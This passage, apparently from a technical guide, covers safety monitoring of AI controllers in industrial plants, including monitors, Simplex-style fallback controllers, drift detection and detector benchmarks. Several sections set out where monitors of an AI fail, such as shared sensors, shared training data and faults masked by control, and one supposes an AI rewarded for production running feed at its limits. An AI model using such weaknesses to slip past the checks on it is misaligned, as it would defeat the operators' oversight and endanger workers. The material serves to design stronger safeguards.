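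An energy balance does the same for heat. Suppose the invented reaction gives off 200 kilowatts and the cooling water carries away only 100. The other 100 kilowatts must be heating the contents, by about 2 °C a minute, regardless of the thermometer reading. This would have revealed the mismatched transmitter while the AI was overheating the vessel. Once the contents settled at 107 °C, heat in and heat out would match again, and the balance would look normal.

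Other checks use signals that equipment gives off anyway. A current sensor clamped around a pump's power cable shows whether the motor is working, even if the control screen is wrong. Vibration can reveal a worn bearing. *From Noise to Knowledge* (2025) compared three programs that detect faults from sound at Rodundwerk II, a pumped-storage hydropower plant in Austria, using recordings of deliberate and naturally occurring faults. Background noise and a shortage of recorded faults make this kind of detection difficult in industry, but recording sound is cheap. *WaveVerif* (2025) proposes leaving an ordinary tablet near a robot and using the noise of its motors to check that it is doing the right task.

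A controller's emissions can show which program it is running. *Watch Me, but Don't Touch Me!* (2017) describes an electromagnetic sensor that detected malicious code on widely used industrial controllers with 98.9% accuracy, without any connection to them. Power draw can serve the same purpose, although *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) notes that many existing methods struggle with subtle or unfamiliar changes. For an AI, these methods only check whether the controller is running the authorised program. If that program has learned to use too little cooling on hot days, its emissions will still be normal, so a thermometer in the vessel is more useful.

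### Faults that different instruments still share

Two instruments can work by different principles and still rely on the same wrong fact. If a radar and a float both use a drawing that gives the wrong tank height, they will agree on the wrong level. Xia found a similar weakness in the grid experiment. When the network's records listed a solar installation on the wrong electrical phase, the independent meters had the same error. Even the best gate then approved 12% of unsafe requests, compared with 42% for the gate that used only the usual data.

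A faulty calibration reference can cause errors in gauges that use different technologies, just as it can in identical ones. Adjusting both gauges to match the reference makes their readings agree more closely than before, even though both are wrong. Preckshot suggests having different staff calibrate separate channels, and using different reference instruments would also be sensible.

Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes diversity as protection against uncertainty, so engineers use more of it when they know less or when a failure would be worse. By that standard, a plant with a new AI controller has good reason to use it. But a different type of gauge needs its own spare parts, training and test procedure, and Buncefield showed that a poorly understood test can disable the device. More comparisons also mean more false alarms. When Xia increased the number of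 independent meters from one to sixteen, the gate approved fewer unsafe requests but rejected 37% of the safe ones, up from 11%.

With four false alarms a day from each pair of gauges, a plant that compared 100 pairs would have 400 a day, and its operators would soon stop investigating them. It is better to compare only the few quantities that determine whether the plant is safe, and to set the thresholds so that alarms are rare enough to be worth investigating.

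## Monitors that watch the AI itself

A trip acts only after the plant has left its normal range, and on the invented reactor it may ruin a batch. A *monitor*, which can act earlier, is a device or program that watches the AI or the plant and can take control from the AI, for instance by returning the cooling valve to an ordinary PID controller. It works as a barrier only if the fault that causes the AI's error does not also cause an error in the monitor, and several popular designs do not meet this condition.

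Adelard sorts monitors by what they read. Environment monitors read the AI's inputs, health monitors read its internal state, and behaviour monitors read its outputs.

| Monitor | What it reads | What it can catch | What it shares with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Inputs, such as the cooling water's temperature | Conditions the AI has not trained for | Often the sensors, and the training data if the monitor learned from them |
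| Health | Confidence scores or values inside the network | Some inputs that confuse the network | Sensors, training data and usually the code |
| Behaviour | Commands, such as a valve position | Commands outside a safe range | Little if the range is fixed, but a sensor if the range depends on a reading |

The review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) also suggests monitoring the flow of data and the AI's response time.

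### Inputs

An AI's *operational design domain* is the range of conditions its designers intend it to work in. A simple environment monitor uses fixed rules to check whether conditions are within that range. For example, if the cooling water was never warmer than 12 °C in the winter records that the earlier AI learned from, a thermometer in the water pipe and one line of logic could return control to the PID controller above that temperature. This would prevent the AI's mistakes on hot days, provided that somebody had realised the water temperature mattered.

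Such rules are harder to write for complicated inputs. Adelard gives the example of a camera that needs good light, a condition much harder to define than a limit on one number. The owner could install lamps and a light meter, or narrow the permitted conditions until a simple rule covers them. Allowing only inputs that engineers have already tested would be safer still, but it would remove much of the reason for using AI.

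Engineers often train another program, called an *out-of-distribution detector*, to recognise inputs unlike the AI's training data. The detector shares the AI's weaknesses because it learns what is normal from the same records. If those records include a month of readings from a wrongly set transmitter, the AI learns to cool too little at those readings and the detector learns to treat them as normal, so it raises no alarm when the fault returns.

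Even with perfect records, a condition's unfamiliarity is not a reliable sign of danger, because an AI may handle a new condition well and make a mistake in a familiar one. Adelard advises plants not to rely heavily on monitors to detect this kind of error, and to examine its consequences in the hazard analysis instead.

### Internal state

The most common health monitor reads a confidence score. Adelard describes several ways to produce one: training the network to output a score with its answer, using the strength of the output signal, and checking whether the answer stays the same when the input changes slightly.

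All of these depend on the same network that may be wrong. Training on winter records fits the network's answers to winter but does nothing to lower its confidence on a hot day. A wrong answer can also be stable, because a network that has learned to cool too little at 85 °C will probably do the same at 84 and 86 °C. A score of 99% does not mean that the AI fails one time in a hundred, and Adelard warns against treating such scores as probabilities or using them in reliability calculations.

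Other health monitors compare the values inside the network with values recorded when it gave correct answers. They can detect patterns that the confidence score misses, but they still get all their information about the plant through the network.

### How much these monitors catch

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), Dario, Chenevier and colleagues tested three monitors on a small neural network that finds the runway in images of a landing. The first monitor checked the aircraft's position and angle, which would come from separate sensors in flight. The second checked four simple properties of the image, including brightness. The third compared values inside the network with those from correct detections. All percentages in the table are shares of the 2,212 test images.

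| Monitor | Errors that got through | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% |
| Aircraft position | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Image properties | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Internal values | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Together the monitors caught about half the errors but needlessly rejected almost a third of all images. Dario and colleagues consider that too many for safety-critical use.

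They then corrupted the images. Under the heaviest random noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images. The internal monitor caught only 4.7 of those 81.6 percentage points, because it depended on the network, which the noise had disrupted. The image monitor caught every error, but only by rejecting every image, which is reasonable if the camera is broken. It did badly on one type of blur. At medium severity, the network was wrong on 38.6% of images and the image monitor caught 6.0 of those percentage points, presumably because the blur hardly changed the four properties the monitor measured.

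A network can also fail on inputs that resemble its training data. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) studied a network that detects people in everyday photographs. Without a monitor, the network found 64.3% of them. When three standard out-of-distribution detectors rejected photographs that looked unusual, it still found at most 65.5% of the people in the rest. Most of its misses were in photographs much like its training data.

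Zimmermann and colleagues raised the figure to 84.5% by adding a second, separately trained vision model and training their monitor on examples of missed people. The gain was much smaller on cartoons, sketches and other unfamiliar styles, where the figure rose from 29.1% to 34.2%. The second model adds outside information, but earlier comparisons of AI models showed that two models can make the same mistakes.

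Detectors for control tasks have reached higher scores. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared 15 of them in six environments. The best detector would rank an unfamiliar case as more suspicious than a normal one about 96% of the time. Results depended heavily on the test, and one technique's benefit had appeared ten times too large in an easier pilot.

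A monitor that ranks cases well can still raise many false alarms. *RAPT* (2026) describes a monitor for humanoid robots that caught 72 to 75% of abnormal cases in simulation, with false alarms in 0.5% of normal runs. The best competing monitor caught about 40%. Suppose a monitor on the invented reactor performed as well as *RAPT*'s, and one batch in 1,000 was abnormal. In 10,000 batches, it would catch seven or eight of the ten abnormal ones and raise 50 false alarms, so about seven in eight alarms would be false. The monitor may still be useful as an early warning, but as a barrier it would fail on at least one demand in four, compared with one in a hundred for the trip.

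### The AI's commands and their effects

A behaviour monitor checks each command before it reaches the equipment. On the reactor, it might block any command that would reduce flow through the cooling valve below a minimum or move the valve by more than 5% a minute. If its limits are fixed, the monitor doesn't need the AI's sensors or training data.

The monitor's limits are hard to choose. A cooling flow of 30% may be right at the end of a batch, when the reaction gives off little heat, but dangerous in the middle. A limit that is safe for the whole batch wastes cooling water at the end. The monitor could adjust the limit to the temperature, but if it used the AI's thermometer, a mismatched transmitter would give both a wrong reading. Winther and Fredriksen add that a monitor limits how clever the AI can be, because it discards any command that breaks its rules, even one better than a conventional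 controller would have chosen.

Adelard suggests testing a planned sequence of actions on a digital twin, a simulation of the plant, before carrying it out. This suits problems where a good solution is hard to find but easy to check. However, the simulation must be accurate in unusual conditions. If engineers also trained the AI on it, the AI and the check will share the simulation's errors.

A monitor can let the AI's commands through and watch what happens to the plant. Winther and Fredriksen point out that this gives the AI the most freedom, because the monitor intervenes at the last possible moment. Such a monitor also detects a jammed valve, which a check on commands would miss. The drawback is lost time. If the AI shuts off the cooling, a behaviour monitor can block the command at once, while a monitor that watches the temperature has to wait for the vessel to warm up. Some dangers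 don't show up in the measurements, so this approach is acceptable only for those that do, and only if the process is slow.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

Taking control away from the AI helps only if something else can run the plant. The usual design combines an untrusted controller (the AI) with a simple monitor and a simple, trusted controller. Engineers call this *Simplex*, *run-time assurance* or a *safety bag*, depending on their field and the details of the design. Lui Sha and colleagues proposed Simplex in 1994 for trying out new controllers on safety-critical systems.

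The monitor must hand control to the fallback controller while the fallback can still keep the plant safe. Handing over while the plant is still safe may be too late, because a reactor at 99 °C may be unharmed but warming too fast for the fallback to stop in time. Engineers therefore work out the *recoverable region*, the set of states from which the fallback can bring the plant back to normal.

On the invented reactor, the fallback is a PID controller that can open the cooling valve fully. Suppose it needs a minute and a half to stop a rise in temperature, and the owner wants to stay below 100 °C so that the trip never has to act. If *T* is the temperature and *r* is its rise in degrees per minute, the cautious rule is:

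*hand over when T + 1.5 × r ≥ 100 °C*

When cooling stops and the contents warm by 4 °C a minute, the monitor has to hand over at 94 °C, or at 88 °C if they warm by 8 °C a minute. A fixed limit of 94 °C would be too late at the faster rate, and the temperature could reach 106 °C. If the monitor checks only every 30 seconds, the 1.5 in the formula becomes 2, and the handover temperatures fall to 92 and 84 °C.

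The recoverable region can also shrink. If warm cooling water doubled the time the fallback needs to three minutes, the monitor would have to hand over control at 88 °C even for the slower rise. A monitor set without allowing for this would fail in summer, but one always set for the worst case would take control away from the AI needlessly for most of the year. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) addresses this problem in mobile robots by recalculating the region for current conditions and switching between several fallback controllers. The design stayed safe in tests with deliberately introduced faults.

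The monitor also needs a rule for giving control back. If it returned control as soon as the temperature fell below 94 °C, control might switch between the two controllers every few minutes. To prevent this, the owner could require the temperature to stay close to 80 °C for ten minutes first. However, waiting can keep the cautious controller in charge for long periods. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) reports this for a wheeled robot with a waiting time of 12.45 seconds, although the robot met its safety requirement of staying within 0.9 metres of its path.

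Researchers are also applying the idea to process plants. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026) puts a safety gate on an AI agent that supervises distillation.

The reactor's fallback uses the same cooling valve and water supply as the AI. If the valve jams or the water main bursts, switching to the fallback doesn't help, and only the trip can still act.

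### With and without a separate safety system

Winther and Fredriksen apply this design to two kinds of existing plant. The first already has an independent safety system. The owner keeps the old controller and adds the AI beside it, and a monitor selects which of the two to use in each control cycle. Suppose the AI causes ten dangerous deviations a year, and the monitor and old controller fail to correct one in a hundred. The safety system then has to act 0.1 times a year, or once every ten years on average. If it fails one time in a hundred, there will be an average of 0.001 accidents a year, assuming no shared faults.

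Winther and Fredriksen argue that the AI in such a plant could even keep learning while it runs the process, since safety does not depend on how the AI behaves. Adelard would restrict continuous learning to uses where the plant can tolerate anything the AI might do. The two positions agree only if the trip can handle everything the AI might learn to do, including increasing the feed rate.

In the other kind of plant, the old controller itself keeps the process safe, and there is no separate safety system behind it. With the same figures, the 0.1 failures a year become 0.1 accidents, or one every ten years. To get back to 0.001, the monitor and old controller together could fail on only one deviation in 10,000. Winther and Fredriksen would require the owner to support three claims:

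1. The monitor detects when the plant leaves defined bounds, and hands over before it becomes unsafe.
2. The old controller can then keep the plant out of an unsafe state.
3. Neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old controller fail.

The switching rule above supports the claim about detection if the monitor has its own thermometer and the figure of a minute and a half is right.

Even if the old controller has run the reactor safely for 20 years, that record covers only starting conditions the controller created itself. The AI might run the vessel hotter or feed it faster, and would hand over control when conditions were at their worst. The owner has to test the old controller from those conditions.

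Interference can also be subtle. A PID controller responds partly to how long an error has lasted. If it keeps calculating on standby while the AI holds a temperature different from the controller's setpoint, it can build up a large correction for an error it cannot fix, and may then move the valve the wrong way when it takes over. Engineers know this problem and can make the standby controller track the valve's actual position, but they have to remember to do it.

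Winther and Fredriksen prefer the plant with a separate safety system, but they consider the other arrangement viable in many situations. In their view, this depends mainly on how fast the process can change. A large tank that takes hours to fill leaves time for a handover, while a reaction that runs away in seconds may leave none.

### One computer for the AI and the monitor

A monitor may look separate on a diagram and still depend on the AI. Many control programs combine several readings into one estimate of the plant's state, such as the temperature at the centre of a vessel. Using the same estimate in the monitor is convenient, but if the AI produces it and estimates 80 °C when the centre is at 105 °C, the AI will cool the vessel too little and the monitor will not detect the problem. The monitor should take readings directly from its own sensor, even if they are noisier than the estimate.

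Running the monitor on the same computer as the AI creates other risks. A program that uses up the memory or processor time can stop the monitor, and an attacker who breaks into the AI's software may also reach the monitor's. *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to prevent this on a single chip with a hypervisor, software that divides a computer into separate virtual machines. The AI ran in one virtual machine, and the monitor and fallback controller ran in the other, which also controlled the motors, so the AI could not move anything directly. Three of the paper's seven authors have ties to the company that makes the hypervisor.

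The first test used a motorised arm that balances a pole upright. Nesti and colleagues calculated an instability index that was 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable region. The fallback took over when the index reached 1 and returned control to the AI when it fell to 0.1. When somebody pushed the pole hard, the AI drove it towards instability, and the fallback recovered it.

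The slowest of 10,000 exchanges with the AI took 3.976 of the 4 milliseconds available. Strictly speaking, the monitor should also have predicted the pole's next position, since one bad command could carry it out of the recoverable region between checks. Nesti and colleagues left this prediction out, partly for lack of computing time. They argued that their estimate of the region was cautious, and the problem never occurred in their experiments.

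The second test used a small rover that drove along a corridor and measured distances with a laser scanner (lidar). The monitor reduced the speed limit near obstacles and stopped the rover if it came too close. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor ordered a stop within 100 milliseconds. In a simulated attack that doubled the AI's speed commands, the monitor slowed the rover near the walls, and it reached the end without a collision.

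These tests are good evidence that a monitor can keep working when an AI on the same chip is faulty or hijacked, but they don't show that the two are independent. The AI and the monitor share a circuit board, and on the rover both virtual machines ran versions of the same operating system. More importantly, the AI and the monitor used the same lidar. If the lidar placed a wall too far away, both would let the rover drive into it. Nesti and colleagues recommend a separate check for sensor faults but did not build one. On the invented reactor, the same design could isolate the software perfectly and still let the vessel overheat because of one faulty thermometer.

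### Should AI be part of a barrier?

So far, the monitor and fallback have been simple and the AI has stayed outside the barrier. Winther and Fredriksen think this should be the normal approach. If the AI performed the safety function, tests alone could not establish that it was reliable enough, so engineers would have to understand or constrain its inner workings, which would make it less capable. A simple safety device makes this unnecessary. They suggest that even in cars, a cable in the road and a few lines of code could keep the car in its lane, and radar or lidar with simple rules could prevent collisions.

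The best argument for making AI part of the safety function comes from machines that work near people. In *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues at the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS describe a robot arm in a hall that workers share with automated vehicles. The arm has to stop for a worker, but stopping for every vehicle would waste time. A light barrier detects anything that breaks its beam, so it is poor at telling workers from vehicles. Nobody can write an exact rule for what a person looks like in a camera image, especially one that covers someone crouching or half hidden behind a box. AI can learn to recognise people from examples, so Kurzidem and colleagues want to develop and test it as part of the safety function.

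Supporters of simple barriers can fairly reply that the robot arm could be stopped for both people and vehicles, or put in a cage, which would reduce production but not safety. But frequent needless stops tempt people to bypass a barrier, and a cage doesn't help if a person and a robot must work on the same part. Winther and Fredriksen themselves concede that AI is sometimes the only realistic option, and give autonomous driving as an example.

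AI may not be good enough for a task even when the task requires it. In a test by Kurzidem and colleagues that deliberately included difficult cases, the AI missed 1,897 of 7,532 people, or about 25%. Their target was fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. They calculated that combining nine consecutive images would meet this target, because 0.2518 to the ninth power is about 0.000004.

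As they acknowledge, the calculation works only if the errors in the nine images are independent. The errors would rarely be independent, because a worker who bends down to tie a shoelace looks much the same in all nine images, so an AI that misses the worker in the first will probably miss them in the rest. The calculation also compares the chance of failure per sighting with a limit on failures per hour. If workers approached the arm 100 times an hour, even independent errors would give about 0.0004 failures an hour, 40 times the limit.

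Better hardware does not solve this problem. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs person detection on two matching computers that check each other. The longest delay from camera to stop signal was 58 milliseconds, in which a worker walking at 1.6 metres a second would cover about 9 centimetres. If one computer fails, the other continues to protect the worker. But the paper does not report how often the system misses people, and two computers with the same AI would probably miss the same ones. It describes the design as a path towards industrial use and does not claim full certification.

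The networks that Dario's and Zimmermann's groups tested were small or a few years old, and current models would probably miss fewer people. Supporters of AI in barriers still have to show how many people these models would miss in the plant where the machine will work. The hypothetical reactor doesn't need AI to detect overheating, since a thermometer and a fixed limit can do it.

Kurzidem and colleagues also use a compromise, a conventional program that detects movement and serves as a backup when the AI misses someone. It would detect a crouching worker only if the worker moved. It would also react to the vehicles. If the designers used the AI to decide which movements the program should ignore, the program would also ignore any worker the AI mistook for a vehicle.

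## Dangers that process measurements do not show

Most barriers monitor *process parameters*, which are measured quantities such as temperature, pressure, level and flow. The readings can all be accurate and normal while the plant moves towards an accident. On the invented reactor, a thermometer and a fixed limit can detect overheating, but some dangers leave the temperature at 80 °C until little time remains to act.

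### A quantity that nobody measures

A thermometer measures the temperature of a vessel's contents but not how much heat they could still release. Suppose each 100 kg of unreacted feed in the invented reactor would warm the contents by 30 degrees if it all reacted at once without cooling. When the thermometer reads 80 °C, the contents could reach 110 °C if the vessel holds 100 kg of unreacted feed, but 140 °C if it holds 200 kg, which is well above the 120 °C at which control is lost.

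The AI could cause such a build-up by adding feed faster than the reaction uses it, perhaps because a weak batch of catalyst has slowed the reaction. The trip would then stop the feed, but 200 kg of unreacted feed would already be inside, and the emergency cooling would have to remove all the heat it released.

The owner can estimate the heat still to come by subtracting the heat removed so far from the total heat that the feed could release. The feed meter gives the total, and the flow and warming of the cooling water give the heat removed. The estimate is approximately correct while the process temperature stays constant.

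Sometimes a plant does measure the right quantity, but only over part of its range.

### The Texas City explosion

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery in Texas were restarting a distillation tower after a month of maintenance. The tower was 170 feet tall, but its level transmitter measured only a 5-foot span near the bottom. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) reconstructed the day in its *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007).

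The night shift began filling the tower at 2:15 a.m. An alarm sounded at 3:09, when the transmitter's reading reached 72%. A separate switch, set slightly higher, should have sounded a second alarm but did not. The operator stopped filling when the reading was 99%, but the true level was about 13 feet, above the transmitter's range. The day shift started the feed again at 9:51 a.m. with the outlet valve closed, and no product left the tower until 12:59 p.m.

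| Time | Transmitter reading | Level the reading implied | True level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 8.65 ft | 67 ft |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 8.4 ft | 98 ft |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 8 ft | 140 ft |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 7.9 ft | 158 ft |

At 1:14 p.m., liquid flowed out of the top of the tower and the relief valves opened, sending it to a drum with an open stack, which overflowed. The vapour ignited six minutes later. The explosion killed 15 workers and injured 180 others, according to the CSB.

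Operators had already reported that the transmitter was inaccurate, but supervisors put off the repair until after the start-up. The furnace heating the liquid was running from 9:55 a.m., and some level gauges read low when the liquid becomes hotter and lighter. A perfectly accurate transmitter with the same range would have stayed at 100%, which would have been a better warning than a falling level, but the reading would have been the same at 10 feet as at 158 feet.

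The tower had no other level indication and no automatic safety device. Comparing the flows in and out would have revealed the problem. The tower's size suggests that its contents grew by roughly 800 gallons a minute between 11:16 and 11:50, while no product flowed out. But CSB found that the control board did not display the imbalance clearly enough to alert the operators.

An AI trained on the unit's history might not have helped. Most earlier start-ups had also produced high levels in this tower, so the AI could have learned to class a high level during start-up as normal. Start-ups also make up only a small part of any plant's data, although they account for a large part of its danger. Amoco, the refinery's previous owner, had found from 15 years of records that incidents were ten times more likely during start-up than in normal operation.

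### Control that hides a fault

The invented reactor loses its heat through the wall of the cooling jacket. Suppose scale from the water slowly builds up on this wall (*fouling*). The scale slows heat transfer, so the AI opens the cooling valve a little further each week. After six months, the valve has gone from 40% to 95% open, but the temperature is still exactly 80 °C.

The table assumes that the reaction gives off 200 kilowatts, that water enters at 15 °C, and that flow through the valve is proportional to its opening, reaching 5 kg a second when the valve is fully open.

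| | Clean jacket | Fouled jacket |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature of the contents | 80 °C | 80 °C |
| Cooling valve | 40% open | 95% open |
| Water leaving the jacket | 39 °C | 25 °C |
| Heat removed | 200 kW | 200 kW |
| Most heat the jacket could remove at 80 °C | 257 kW | 202 kW |

The reserve has shrunk from 57 kilowatts to 2. If the water supply warms by 3 degrees in spring, the fouled jacket can remove only 192 kilowatts with the valve fully open, and the contents start to heat up. The clean jacket could easily have removed enough heat. The trip would still act at 100 °C, but if the emergency water runs through the same jacket, the scale weakens the emergency cooling too.

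The valve position is the simplest signal that would reveal this. An alarm at 70% open would have sounded months earlier, at almost no cost. It would not identify the cause, however, because warmer water or a higher feed rate also makes the AI open the valve. A heat balance can separate these causes, but comparing heat in with heat out is not enough, since both are 200 kilowatts throughout. The owner has to calculate how easily heat passes through the wall:

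*heat transfer = heat removed ÷ (temperature of contents − temperature of water in jacket)*

If the jacket water is assumed to be at its outlet temperature, the calculated heat transfer per degree of temperature difference falls from 4.9 to 3.6 kilowatts, a loss of 25%. Warmer water or extra feed would leave this figure about the same. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) uses neural networks to estimate this quantity, because controllers that compensate for fouling make the quantity hard to infer from other measurements.

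Simulations show how well ordinary controllers can hide a disturbance. In *OperAItor* (2026), cooling water 3 degrees warmer than normal changed the pressure in a distillation column by at most 0.011 bar, while the cooling valve went from about 60% to 69% open. In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026), the controller responded to fouling in a stirred reactor by opening the cooling valve until it could open no further. The plant could then recover only if the feed was reduced. *A Theory-Guided Advanced Regulatory Control Synthesis for Cooling-Limited Exothermic Semi-Batch Reactors* (2026) describes a control system that adjusts the feed according to how much cooling the reactor is using.

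An AI may mask faults better than a PID controller because it can adjust several things at once. If it opened the valve to 65%, reduced the feed by a few per cent and slightly lowered the working temperature, no single signal would stand out. *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* (2026) uses a simulated plant to test a check that makes small deliberate changes to one of the controller's targets and measures how the plant responds. A fault can alter that response even when the readings stay close to their targets.

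### Detecting a slow drift

A fixed limit judges each reading by itself, so it is slow to detect a small change that lasts. The *cumulative-sum test*, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds the evidence up. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives the formula for an upward shift:

*Cₙ = max(0, Cₙ₋₁ + (xₙ − μ) − k), with an alarm when Cₙ > h*

Here *x* is the latest reading and μ is its normal value. The allowance *k* is usually half the shift that the owner wants to detect. Subtracting *k* at each reading pulls the total back towards zero while the plant is running normally. The total never goes below zero, so a long period of normal readings cannot cancel out later evidence of a fault.

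On the reactor, *x* could be the loss of heat transfer, calculated once an hour. Suppose the readings have a standard deviation of 1 unit and the owner wants to detect a lasting shift of 1 unit, so *k* is 0.5. After the shift, each reading adds 0.5 to the total on average. The table gives average results, using Bourazas's values and approximation for the cumulative sum.

| Test | Readings between false alarms | Readings needed to detect the shift |
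|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit, 3 units above normal | 741 | 44 |
| Cumulative sum, *h* = 3.5 | 200 | 7 |
| Cumulative sum, *h* = 5.1 | 1,000 | 10 |

Raising *h* from 3.5 to 5.1 delays detection by about three hours and reduces false alarms from one every eight days to one every six weeks. This is a good tradeoff for detecting fouling, which takes months, but the added delay would be far too long for detecting a sudden loss of cooling in a reactor with a process safety time of ten minutes.

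These figures assume that each reading is independent of the one before, which is rarely true in a plant. If successive readings have a correlation of 0.5, the average time between false alarms at *h* = 3.5 drops from 200 readings to 38. The standard remedy is to predict each reading from earlier ones and apply the test to the prediction errors.

The owner also has to choose what to test. A cumulative sum of the reactor's temperature would never detect the fouling, because the AI keeps the average at 80 °C. The normal value should be measured with a clean jacket, because software that recalculates it every month will count the drift as normal. The test will usually miss a deviation that stays smaller than *k*, whatever causes it, and any detector with a threshold has a similar weakness.

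### Small changes that are unsafe together

Plants usually set a separate limit for each quantity. The owner of the hypothetical reactor might set three limits that are each sensible on their own: the feed may rise by 10%, the cooling water may warm by 5 degrees, and the jacket may lose 10% of its heat transfer before cleaning.

| Change | Heat released | Most the clean or fouled jacket can remove | Reserve |
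|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 kW | 257 kW | 57 kW |
| Feed up 10% | 220 kW | 257 kW | 37 kW |
| Water 5 °C warmer | 200 kW | 237 kW | 37 kW |
| Heat transfer down 10% | 200 kW | 235 kW | 35 kW |
| All three | 220 kW | 217 kW | −3 kW |

Any two of these changes together leave a reserve of at least 15 kilowatts, so an engineer who tested them in pairs would find nothing wrong. An AI rewarded for production is more likely than an operator to run the feed at its upper limit for weeks, including the week when the water is warm and the jacket is due for cleaning.

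Adelard accepts that an AI could tune settings within fixed ranges, provided the owner can show that every combination within those ranges is safe. For ten settings, testing only a low, middle and high value of each would require 59,049 tests. It is easier to limit the quantity that matters, here the cooling reserve, which a short program can calculate from the feed rate, water temperature and heat transfer.

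### Changes faster than the measurement

Some measurements arrive too late to be useful. Chemical analysers commonly have this problem because they have to take a sample and process it. In the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers use to compare fault detectors, the analysers take a sample every 6 or 15 minutes and need the same time again to produce a result. Just before a new result arrives, the latest available one is therefore 12 or 30 minutes out of date. The invented reactor could go from normal operation to loss of control in 10 minutes.

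A thermometer's reading lags behind the true temperature by roughly the rate of change multiplied by the response time. A reactor thermometer with a response time of 30 seconds reads 2 °C low when the contents warm by 4 °C a minute. Late in a runaway, at 40 °C a minute, it would read 20 °C low. Software can estimate the present temperature from the trend, but it cannot recover information that the instrument has not yet collected. For fast changes, a low-flow trip on the cooling water is a better safeguard.

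### A safeguard that has already failed

If a contractor closes the hand valve on the reactor's emergency water supply and forgets to reopen it, the measured temperature, pressure, level and flow do not change. No detector that uses only these measurements can find the fault until the reactor trips and needs the water.

This happened at Texas City as well as Buncefield. Technicians had started checking the tower's critical alarms the day before the explosion, but a supervisor told them to stop because there was no time. He then signed the start-up procedure as if the checks had been finished. Such checks are meant to include the high-level switch that stayed silent.

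Owners have to look for these failures directly. Besides running proof tests, they can fit a position switch to the hand valve, put a pressure gauge on the emergency main and keep a list of every bypassed trip. A program could monitor all of these and prevent the AI from raising production while a safeguard is out of service.

### Tests on a simulated plant

The Tennessee Eastman process has a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor and a stripper, with 52 recorded variables. Researchers introduce numbered faults and count how often a detector detects them. Almost every method has failed to detect three of these faults: a step change in the temperature of one feed (fault 3), random variation in the same temperature (fault 9) and a sticking cooling valve on the condenser (fault 15).

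*Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring* (2026) compared eight methods, including its own neural network, which did best overall.

| Fault | Faulty samples the best method flagged | Normal samples it flagged in the same run | Faulty samples the other seven flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17.9% | 12.9% | 3.1–14.0% |
| 9 | 16.8% | 5.1% | 2.3–10.6% |
| 15 | 21.9% | 4.5% | 5.3–13.8% |

For fault 3, the best method raised alarms nearly as often before the fault as after it. The detector in *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* (Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues, 2026) was no more successful. Guessing would rank faulty data as more suspicious than normal data 50% of the time, and the detector did so 50.0% of the time for fault 3, 53.7% for fault 9 and 51.9% for fault 15.

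These faults may be hard to detect partly because they have so little effect. A sticking valve makes almost no difference while it hardly needs to move, but it could be dangerous if the plant ever needs it to move quickly.

Fault 5, a step change in the temperature of the condenser's cooling water, is better evidence that control hides faults. *Fault Detection and Identification using Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) found that all 41 process measurements returned to normal after about ten hours, leaving only the cooling-water valve in an unusual position. Six of the eight methods in *Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring* flagged only 27 to 37% of the samples from the 40 hours of this fault, equivalent to 11 to 15 hours of alarms. They probably detected the disturbance at first, then stopped detecting it as the controllers compensated. The other two methods flagged 99.9% of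 the samples.

Preparing data for a detector can also remove the evidence of a fault. Fault 4 is a step change in the temperature of the reactor's cooling water, and the best method flagged 99.9% of the fault's samples. The method used by Ammar Khodja and colleagues scored only 51.5% on their own measure. One likely reason is that they subtracted the average from each stretch of data before analysing it. Once the controller has settled the cooling valve in a new position, this subtraction hides the change.

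Training a detector on more kinds of operation does not necessarily help it find faults. Ammar Khodja and colleagues point out that a detector trained on every operating condition at once accepts such a wide range of readings as normal that moderate faults fall within it. *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) studies this weakness in plants that switch between products.

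### Tests on a small water-treatment plant

The Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT) is a small but real plant that purifies about five gallons of water a minute in six stages, according to *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026). Its 2015 data set covers a period of normal operation followed by 41 deliberate attacks, some subtle and some crude. An attack may affect only the process measurements or only the network traffic, so a detector needs both kinds of data to work well.

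Detectors that do well on one part of this data can do badly on another. *A Radon-Nikodým Perspective on Anomaly Detection* (2025) tested 13 methods on six segments. One method ranked first on the third segment, with a score of 0.81, and last on the fourth, with 0.07. *Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2025), a review, reports that detectors perform consistently worse on WADI, a similar benchmark for water distribution, than on SWaT. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) reports that rankings can change substantially with the choice of metric, tuning and test procedure.

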